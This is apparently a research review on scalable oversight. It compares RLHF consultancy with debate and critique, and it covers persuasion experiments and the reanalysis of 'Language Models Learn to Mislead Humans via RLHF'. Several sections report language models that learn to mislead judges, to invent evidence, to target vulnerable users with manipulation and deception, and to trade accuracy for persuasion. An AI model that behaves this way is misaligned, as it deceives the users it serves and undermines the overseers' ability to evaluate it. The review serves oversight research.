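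In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had judges assess 160 of the 250 questions. This time, correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The training method could therefore improve the models, and the harm came mainly from what it rewarded.

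On programming, the control also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether a program was correct. The reading result is harder to interpret. The control rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and many judges answered "unsure". Since "unsure" counted as a rejection, the false positive rate may have been low because the explanations gave judges little help, rather than because judges had become better at telling right from wrong.

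### What the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading models had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model asked about Russell's greatest fear would usually have had to guess, unless the answer appeared in the first page or so.

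The reward model received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. It also lacked the verified quotations and opposing arguments that judges had in Khan and colleagues' debates.

Chandna and colleagues began looking for problems when they ran the code themselves and found that, after training, their models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions. One might expect this from models that can't work out the answer and earn their reward through their arguments.

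They then repeated the training with the general reward, but let both the model and the reward model read the whole story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. These changes allowed the model to raise $R^*$ in the formula above.

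In a further run, Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in their run of the original code, and they conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared. Their definition requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues' claim also covers a model that becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate. Testing whether that was still happening would have required human judges, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study.

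The two groups disagree about whether the original set-up was realistic. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because human evaluators normally have limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits, and they consider the flaws serious bugs that probably inflated the effect.

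The objection seems right about ordinary RLHF, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would let it read them. The reading results better support the narrower claim that if neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, training for approval teaches the model to persuade. That could still matter for oversight, because a developer who trains a model on questions nobody can settle may be in much the same position. Despite the bugs, real people did accept more wrong answers after the training.

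The programming result is less exposed to this criticism because any correct program passed the two easiest tests and earned the reward. Still, the code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment. The original study is still influential despite the criticism. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes it as the closest earlier result.

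### Weak models and hurried judges

The experiment is also weak evidence about models stronger than their judges, because training made its small models more persuasive without making them much more knowledgeable. A much more capable model might find it easier to be right, so approval and accuracy would rise together. It might also be better at finding arguments that fool people. The experiment did not vary the models' ability, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

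The study also did not vary the judges' skill or the time they had. Three minutes is short, but Wen and colleagues point out that much real feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. The study also asked judges only whether an answer was right. More detailed feedback, such as marking the sentence that contains an error, might be harder to exploit.

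Another limit is that each judge heard from only one model, so nobody pointed out that the statistics were invented or supplied a test that the program would fail. The results therefore fit Khan and colleagues' finding about consultants and don't contradict their finding about debaters.

### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems. But in those cases the feedback, such as a thumbs-up, came from users, and the researchers think ratings from paid annotators may have a different effect. Unlike annotators, whose job is to check answers, users may reward a reply simply because it is pleasant to read.

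Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer checking a random sample of conversations would then see mostly good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of reward can teach models to manipulate and deceive, but not how often they would succeed with real users.

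Similar failures occur without human ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), long training against an AI evaluator eventually made accuracy collapse while the reward kept rising.

### Selecting for persuasion

The largest human experiments on optimised persuasion concern politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The study measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between participants and a control group. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation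 of 0.84).

The researchers further optimised some of the models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N with human persuasion as the target. They also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the effects of these and two other changes, in percentage points.

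| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

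Selecting replies for persuasion increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by about a third from a baseline of 7.3 points and made them slightly less accurate. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 30.0% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

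The inaccuracy seems to have been mostly a by-product of making more claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Selecting for persuasion therefore favoured replies packed with claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. So rewarding persuasion can make a model less truthful even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, as long as people respond to the amount of information and don't notice the errors.

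In the same study, accuracy depended on whether a model was more capable or only more optimised for persuasion. Among open models given the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with a 1.83-point increase in persuasion. Selecting replies for persuasion made them more persuasive but less accurate. The pattern was less clear among commercial models, whose developers train them in different and undisclosed ways. For example, GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

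These results do not directly test oversight. Most political questions have no agreed correct answer, so the study measured whether the supporting claims were accurate, not whether people reached the right conclusion. The participants were also giving their own opinions, and nobody asked them to check the model's claims. Finally, the researchers deliberately selected for persuasion, whereas Wen and colleagues used rewards meant to reflect answer quality.

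### Whether people notice

Training a model on human approval would reward accuracy if people could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found little sign that they can. They compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders such as champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also just as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot.

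The AI models' advantage again seemed to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The models had instructions to persuade but no special training for it, so the study supports only one step of the argument, that people's reactions would do little to penalise false claims.

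Experience with a model may not solve this problem unless people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant. For some people, the assistant argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference was not reliable. Raters who never learn whether their verdicts were correct are in a similar position, so more experience with the model may not make them harder to mislead.

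## Whether added skill helps the truth more than it helps falsehood

Models became more persuasive in both 2024 studies, but judges became more accurate with Khan and colleagues' debaters and less accurate with Wen and colleagues' approval-trained models. Both results fit the same rule, that added skill makes judges more accurate if it helps a model argue for right answers more than for wrong ones, and less accurate if it does the opposite. It is much harder for added skill to favor right answers when a model argues alone than when it faces an equally skilled opponent.

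### A model arguing alone

Suppose a consultant argues for one of two answers and has the right one half the time. Let $p_C$ be the chance that the judge accepts its answer when it is correct, and $p_I$ the chance when it is incorrect. The judge gives a correct verdict by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so

$$\text{judge accuracy}=\tfrac12\,p_C+\tfrac12\,(1-p_I)=\tfrac12+\frac{p_C-p_I}{2}$$

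The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between $p_C$ and $p_I$. A consultant who always wins has $p_C=p_I=1$, which leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

For example, suppose a consultant on QuALITY questions starts with $p_C=0.90$ and $p_I=0.40$, so the judge is 75% accurate. The developer then selects the consultant's arguments for persuasiveness, and both chances rise, to 0.95 and 0.70. The consultant now wins 82.5% of the time instead of 65%, but the judge's accuracy drops to 62.5%, because the judge's acceptance rate rose by 30 points for wrong answers and only 5 for right ones. The rate for right answers could not have risen by more than 10 points, since it was already 90%.

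A consultant who wins most of the time limits how accurate the judge can be, because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant wins a share $w$ of the time, and $w$ is above one half, the judge is most accurate when the consultant loses only while arguing for the wrong answer. Judge accuracy is then $1.5-w$, so a consultant who wins 90% of the time can't leave the judge more than 60% accurate, however honest its style. Critics of the comparison consider it unrealistic to make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

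The gap $p_C-p_I$ also determines what a model would learn from the judge. If the model receives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right answer gets $p_C-p_I$ more reward on average than a wrong one. In the example, this difference falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure this kind of incentive instead of judge accuracy. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the time when it was free to choose, so this judge would look very accurate, even though the model would get the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

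### Two equal debaters

When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends on the model's Elo ratings for right and wrong answers, $E_C$ and $E_I$. Let $S$ be the average of the two ratings, which represents the skill that the copies share, and let $T$ be the truth advantage:

$$E_C=S+\frac{T}{2},\qquad E_I=S-\frac{T}{2}$$

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so $S$ cancels:

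$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-T/400}}$$

Accuracy is 64% with a truth advantage of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400, whatever $S$ is. A clearer style or more skilful flattery does not change accuracy if it raises both ratings by the same amount.

An equal opponent therefore keeps shared skill from lowering the judge's accuracy, but doesn't raise that accuracy. Accuracy rises only if $T$ grows, which the formula doesn't guarantee. In the two 2024 tournaments, $T$ grew only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. If debaters got better mainly at tricks that help wrong answers, such as obfuscated arguments, $T$ would shrink and stronger debaters would make judges less accurate.

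The same ratings can roughly model a consultant who has no opponent if we treat the judge as resisting like a debater with a fixed rating. In the table, the truth advantage stays at 200 points and only the shared skill increases.

| Shared skill, relative to the judge's resistance | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
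| 0 | 64% | 36% | 64% | 76% |
| +200 | 85% | 64% | 60% | 76% |
| +400 | 95% | 85% | 55% | 76% |
| +600 | 98% | 95% | 52% | 76% |

As the consultant improves, the judge accepts nearly everything it argues for. To keep the judge's accuracy at 64% in the third row, the consultant's truth advantage would need to be about 500 points instead of 200. So a model with the same modest truth advantage can mislead a judge when it argues alone but do no harm when it argues against itself.

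### Consultants and debaters in the same study

Khan and colleagues used the same methods to make consultants and debaters more persuasive, on the same kind of reading questions, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge both. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved and less accurate as the consultants improved. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each of two debaters 150, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

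With best-of-16 arguments, the AI judge was 54% accurate after a consultancy and 76% accurate after a debate. People were 78% accurate after a consultancy. By the consultancy formula, the AI judge accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while people accepted them 56 points more often. People resisted wrong consultants much better than the AI judge did, although wrong consultants still caused most of people's mistakes.

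Khan and colleagues found that selection improved consultants with wrong answers more than consultants with right ones. They suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so the models had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers, and selection let them explore deceptive approaches. Consistent with this, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of a debater's 16 candidate arguments varied more when the debater had the wrong answer, so picking the best candidate mattered more.

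But the table above shows the same pattern without any deception. Between its second and third rows, acceptance rises by 10 points for right answers and 21 for wrong ones, even though the truth advantage stays the same. The consultants' results could therefore mean either that the consultants got better at deceiving or that the judge already accepted most right answers, which left less room for that rate to rise. In the debates, the truth advantage grew even though the wrong side had a wider choice of arguments.

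The researchers also read the consultancies that people had misjudged. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges asked about contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist. Only 14% of the misjudged consultancies involved a judge going along with a consultant that offered no plausible evidence, so most of the mistakes were not due to gullibility. An opponent with access to the story could have prevented many of them by quoting the missing passage.

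Questioning helped AI judges somewhat. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, the consultants became less persuasive whether they were right or wrong, and judge accuracy rose. By the formula, accuracy could rise only if the wrong consultants lost more persuasiveness than the right ones, so they must have done so.

The evidence that stronger consultants reduce accuracy comes from AI judges. In a separate experiment, people found consultants based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo much less persuasive than those based on GPT-4-Turbo. This fits the claim that stronger models win more often, but it does not establish that people judged the weaker consultants more accurately.

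### Other tests of the condition

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test on 100 school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 did the arguing, in some runs with a calculator, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judged. The researchers compared the probability that the judge gave a right answer when a model argued for it with the probability that it gave a wrong answer when a model argued for that. This is the gap $p_C-p_I$ again, with the judge's stated probabilities in place of its verdicts. (The study's scores are twice the gap, so the figures here are half of them.)

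| What the judge heard | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| One argument, for one side | 0.61 |
| A conversation with a consultant | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| A debate | 0.68 to 0.71 |

In debates, the gap was wider for more persuasive models, as in Khan and colleagues' study. The same was true when the judge read just one argument, so added skill can favour the truth even without an opponent. The researchers found no significant trend for consultants who conversed with the judge.

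They conclude that talking with the model made the judge easier to manipulate. This is hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' finding that longer questioning made consultants less persuasive. Part of the reason may be that the consultants had their own prompt, which told them to answer the judge's questions with the sole goal of convincing it. With 100 questions, one judge and five versions of the arguing models, the test is also too small to settle the matter.

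A more cooperative set-up produced no such benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work through a disagreement instead of trying to win a debate. Using best-of-2 and best-of-4 selection to make the models more persuasive did not meaningfully improve the results. In some cases, moves that lead towards the truth became more reliable, but misleading moves became more misleading, which largely offset the gain. This is roughly what we would expect if the added skill helped right and wrong answers about equally. However, choosing among four candidates is weak optimisation pressure, which may also explain the result.

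### An image experiment with adjustable skill

In August 2026, researchers published a new version of the 2018 pixel experiment. The original compared debate only with random pixels. The new version also included consultancy and let researchers adjust the agents' power step by step.

The judge was a small neural network that saw only 4 of the 36 cells in an image. A far stronger agent saw the whole image, named what it showed, and revealed cells to support that answer. When the agent acted alone, as a consultant, it chose all four cells. In a debate, it chose two, and an opponent chose the other two to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's answer. The three image collections contained handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, and each also came in an altered version on which simple linear classifiers do no better than chance.

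To adjust an agent's power, the researchers had it rank its possible choices of cells by how much each would help it with the judge, then pick at random from the top of the list. An agent limited to the top choice was at full power, while one that could pick from the whole list chose cells at random. The agent always named the answer it expected to do best with the judge, so its answer accuracy shows what a model would learn to say under each set-up.

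The researchers first used a frozen judge that had learned from random cells. As the consultant grew more powerful, the judge's answer accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 percentage points (ordinary digits) to 22.8 points (altered digits). In debates, answer accuracy changed little. At full power, it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its level with random cells, and 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

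The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rose at first on five of the six sets as the consultant gained power and then fell, peaking between 78% and 95% of the way to full power. Cells chosen by moderate selection were more informative than random ones, while those chosen by extreme selection fooled the judge. An experimenter who stopped before the peak could therefore conclude that a stronger consultant helps.

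The researchers see this result as weaker support for debate than it first appears. With random cells, the agent in effect names the answer that the judge favours on average across every possible choice of four cells. On ordinary digits, this average was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for one random set of cells. Debate improved on the average by at most 2.9 points. The opponent mainly limited judge hacking, by keeping the agent away from the rare combinations of cells on which the judge was confidently wrong. It added little of the benefit that the 2018 theory predicts from each side exposing the other's errors.

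If this interpretation is right, debate should stop outperforming consultancy once the judge is hard to hack. The researchers tested this by training new judges to predict the true labels from the cells that each set-up produced. When these judges could also see the agent's answer, debate did no better than consultancy overall. On ordinary digits, answer accuracy was 94.4% with a consultant and between 88.3% and 94.1% in the various forms of debate. On the altered clothing images, it was 76.2% in the best form of debate and 75.5% in consultancy. The judges learned mostly to trust the agent's answer, but they penalised false answers often enough that honesty was usually the agent's better strategy. Scrambling the information about which agent had revealed which cell made little difference, so the judges evidently gained little from knowing that an opponent had chosen half of the evidence.

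Random evidence may work unusually well for images. A few random cells often hint at the right answer, but the researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The agents also could not explain anything, so the judge had no arguments to learn from. This kind of training also requires an answer key, which a developer who needs scalable oversight may not have. The result is best taken as a warning that debate can beat consultancy with a frozen judge for reasons other than the one its inventors had in mind.

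### Whether people find true claims more persuasive

The truth might have an advantage with people even when nobody argues against a false claim. Jones and colleagues looked for one in 677 conversations from their four experiments on advice. In each conversation, an AI model disagreed with the person's first answer, and its track record gave no clue about whether it was right this time. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

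This is a consultancy, so the formula applies. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people who began at 50% accuracy would end at 55%, even though they had changed their minds in about three quarters of the conversations.

Even this small advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. The researchers estimate that true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones among people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive among those who were 90% confident. The gap was wider mainly because confident people were harder to talk out of a right answer. The model's estimated success in doing so was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, its success fell only from 83% to 77%.

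So the advantage of true claims seems to come more from people's ability to defend what they already know than from the claims' appeal. This is a problem for oversight, where judges usually need help because they do not know the answer. Confidence is also an unreliable safeguard, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The truth had no advantage when the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons. Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation may expose the weaknesses of a false position. The models used mathematics and general principles more often when defending right answers. They made misleading statements in 68% of conversations where they defended wrong answers, but in only 5% of those where they defended right ones. Misleading statements and flattery were both associated with winning people over, whereas mathematics was not. Flattery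 can help either answer, so it is part of the shared skill that an equal opponent would cancel. Misleading statements mostly help wrong answers, so they would reduce the truth's advantage. These are only correlations, however, and a model may flatter people because they have begun to agree.

One of the four experiments bears on whether the truth's advantage shrinks as advisers become more persuasive. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers on questions that people had been confident about.

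| Adviser | Success when right | Success when wrong | Difference | Accuracy by the consultancy formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points | 57.5% |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers on both sides, but by the formula it improved people's accuracy by less than half as much. Khan and colleagues saw a similar decline with stronger consultants, and Jones and colleagues suggest that the truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. The evidence is still weak because, although the truth's advantage was statistically clear for human advisers and marginal for GPT-5, the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.27).

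Human advisers may also have had trouble lying. When they argued against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for an answer they had chosen themselves, the figures were 56% and 43%. The large advantage that right answers had with human advisers could therefore come from people's discomfort or clumsiness in defending what they believe is false, rather than from their being less persuasive in general.

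It is hard to tell whether AI advisers defend right answers better because those answers are true or because the models already favour them. The models could answer the questions correctly when asked neutrally, so their advantage may have come from training that inclined them towards the right answers. If so, it would not carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

Models also sometimes abandoned a wrong answer mid-conversation, but almost never a right one. When the researchers excluded these concessions from the 677 conversations, the truth's overall advantage was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), although it depended slightly more on people's confidence. On the questions that all four experiments shared, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5, which replaced it in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations,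 so this part of the truth's advantage may already be disappearing as models get better at following instructions.

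## Whether the judge can check what it is told

In the two 2024 tournaments, the truth advantage grew with the debaters' strength only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. This suggests that debate helps by giving judges verified facts that they lack, and does little to improve their reasoning about facts they can already see. This kind of help is easy to give when the text is a story, because one sentence may settle a question and a program can confirm that the sentence is in the story. If debate helps mainly by supplying facts, it should help much less when the judge can see everything, and quotations should help judges more than arguments do.

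### What a quotation checker prevents

The checker in Khan and colleagues' debates only compares the words of a quote with the text of the story. A debater arguing that Russell most fears losing his mind can't pass off an invented line as part of the story. But it can quote a real line out of context, explain it wrongly, or leave out lines that count against its answer, and only the opponent can correct this.

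Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by having GPT-4-Turbo judge three versions of the debates and consultancies. In one version the models could only quote, in another they could only argue, and in the third they could do both, as in the main study. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate when the models added arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers kept the arguments in the main study because people find them more natural to read.

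Kenton and colleagues take this result to mean that the judge's accuracy on QuALITY comes mostly from the checked quotations, not the arguments. They also doubt that people supervising far more capable systems would have such a tool.

Human judges seem to have relied on the quotations too, as 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they based their decisions mostly on quotes. This left them prone to error when quotations could not settle the question. In 26% of the debates that people misjudged, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. The AI judges, by contrast, sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

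Khan and colleagues expect debates on other subjects to need a similar way of verifying evidence, but see two difficulties. A scientific question may depend on evidence scattered across many publications, whereas the stories they used were only about 8,000 tokens long. A strong model may also have learned things in training that it cannot cite and no tool can easily confirm.

### Short debates between people

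The first experiments on QuALITY gave judges both the story and the arguments, but little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read the stories, argued for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short extracts as evidence. 194 online workers then chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts from both sides, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments.

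Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and extracts. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. Workers who said they had read the extracts did better than those who said they hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Clicking on an extract took workers to that place in the story, so the extracts may have helped mainly by showing them where to look.

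Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having new writers argue against the existing arguments and add extracts of their own. The judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32 freelancers and had five minutes per judgment.

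These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% after also reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after reading the replies. The differences were not statistically significant. In another round, the researchers changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges then abstained more, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

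One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer with the wrong answer quoted a real line about the masters and said they were probably bounty hunters. The other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good objection, but no quotation can prove it, so a judge would have to search the whole story or trust the writer who made it.

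### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, then gave a probability for each answer. If the judge gave the right answer a probability $p$ after choosing to continue $t$ times, the score was

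$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

A judge who became 90% sure of the right answer instead of 80% gained 0.17 points, so this was worth about three more rounds.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). This was the first clear success for debate on QuALITY, but the conditions were not perfectly matched because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the group of participants changed over time.

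The improvement came even though debates showed judges less of the story than consultancies did. Debates revealed 3.5% of it on average and consultancies 5.8%, because consultants quoted more per round and their sessions lasted longer. But a consultant with the wrong answer could choose quotations that hid the problem. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of such a consultant. The information explanation should therefore be refined, because a judge needs to get evidence from someone with a reason to show it as well as check that it is real.

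Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim also becomes more believable when an opponent has the chance to refute it and doesn't. Argument would then help the judge beyond what the quotations provide. But the opponent's silence supports a claim only if the opponent would have found a flaw and had time to mention it. Judges did not always allow that time. In a quarter of the misjudged debates, the judge had stopped after one round.

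When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after GPT-4's debates and 80% after its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. This again suggests that debates need good evidence to work, although GPT-4 was also worse at answering its opponent and at defending wrong answers.

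Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their debates worked when earlier ones had not. Debaters always had to expect another reply, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. Because the study changed all three at once, it doesn't show which mattered. Hiding the story seems the most likely reason, since Khan and colleagues later got good results with a fixed number of rounds and found that questions from human judges made no difference.

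### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study is a more direct test because it used the same method on tasks with and without a hidden text. It covered nine tasks, with 128 questions for each. In its main comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the debating, and the judges ranged from much weaker models to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it saw only the question and the two answers.

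| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five text tasks with everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The tasks in which the judge could see everything included formal logic and school mathematics, where the judge chose between two solutions written as computer code. On the task that combined text with images, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Their results suggest that debate helps little or not at all when the judge can see everything.

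Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself instead of relying on a debate to supply the missing information.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged, 12 on the logic task and 12 on questions about common misconceptions. Eleven of the logic mistakes came from the judge's own faulty reasoning. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. A debater can supply a fact the judge lacks, but pointing out a logical error helps only if the judge can recognise it. In six of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer exploited the ambiguity.

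Developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours judges answering alone, and that training them to judge, even a little, might make debates more useful.

### Critics

A critic could help even when nothing is hidden from the judge, if finding an error is harder than recognising one. A judge may overlook a bug in a program but see it at once when shown an input that makes the program fail. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues studied this kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of this and a later study, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to critique. Whether people keep up with stronger models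 may therefore depend on whether critiques improve faster than outputs become harder to critique.

Of the studies in which the judge can see the material, Elasky and colleagues' is the most favourable to debate. The proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model, decides whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, writing at the same time. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution throughout, decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither version requires a model to argue for an answer it disagrees with. The study used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solution is right only if it matches the hidden answer grid.

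The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts nearly everything. F1 is a score for how well a judge picks out one kind of answer. For wrong answers it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{wrong answers rejected}}{2\times\text{wrong answers rejected}+\text{right answers rejected}+\text{wrong answers accepted}}$$

The score for right answers works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100. The judge is 60% accurate. Its F1 is 0.75 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, since it never rejects any. Its macro-F1 is therefore only 0.375, or 37.5 points.

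Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge, and 14.0 for the stronger pair of Qwen models. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, because the judge did better in consultancy with that prompt. The difference between debate and consultancy was not significant for the weaker Qwen pair or for the two gpt-oss models, which are open models from OpenAI.

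Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that judges rejected hardly changed. For instance, a critic might give an input on which a program failed, or show that the proposed rule for a puzzle did not fit one of the grids. A judge can check this kind of evidence but, unlike with a verified quotation, has to do the checking itself.

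### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic has to give the judge a "usable advantage". For that, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

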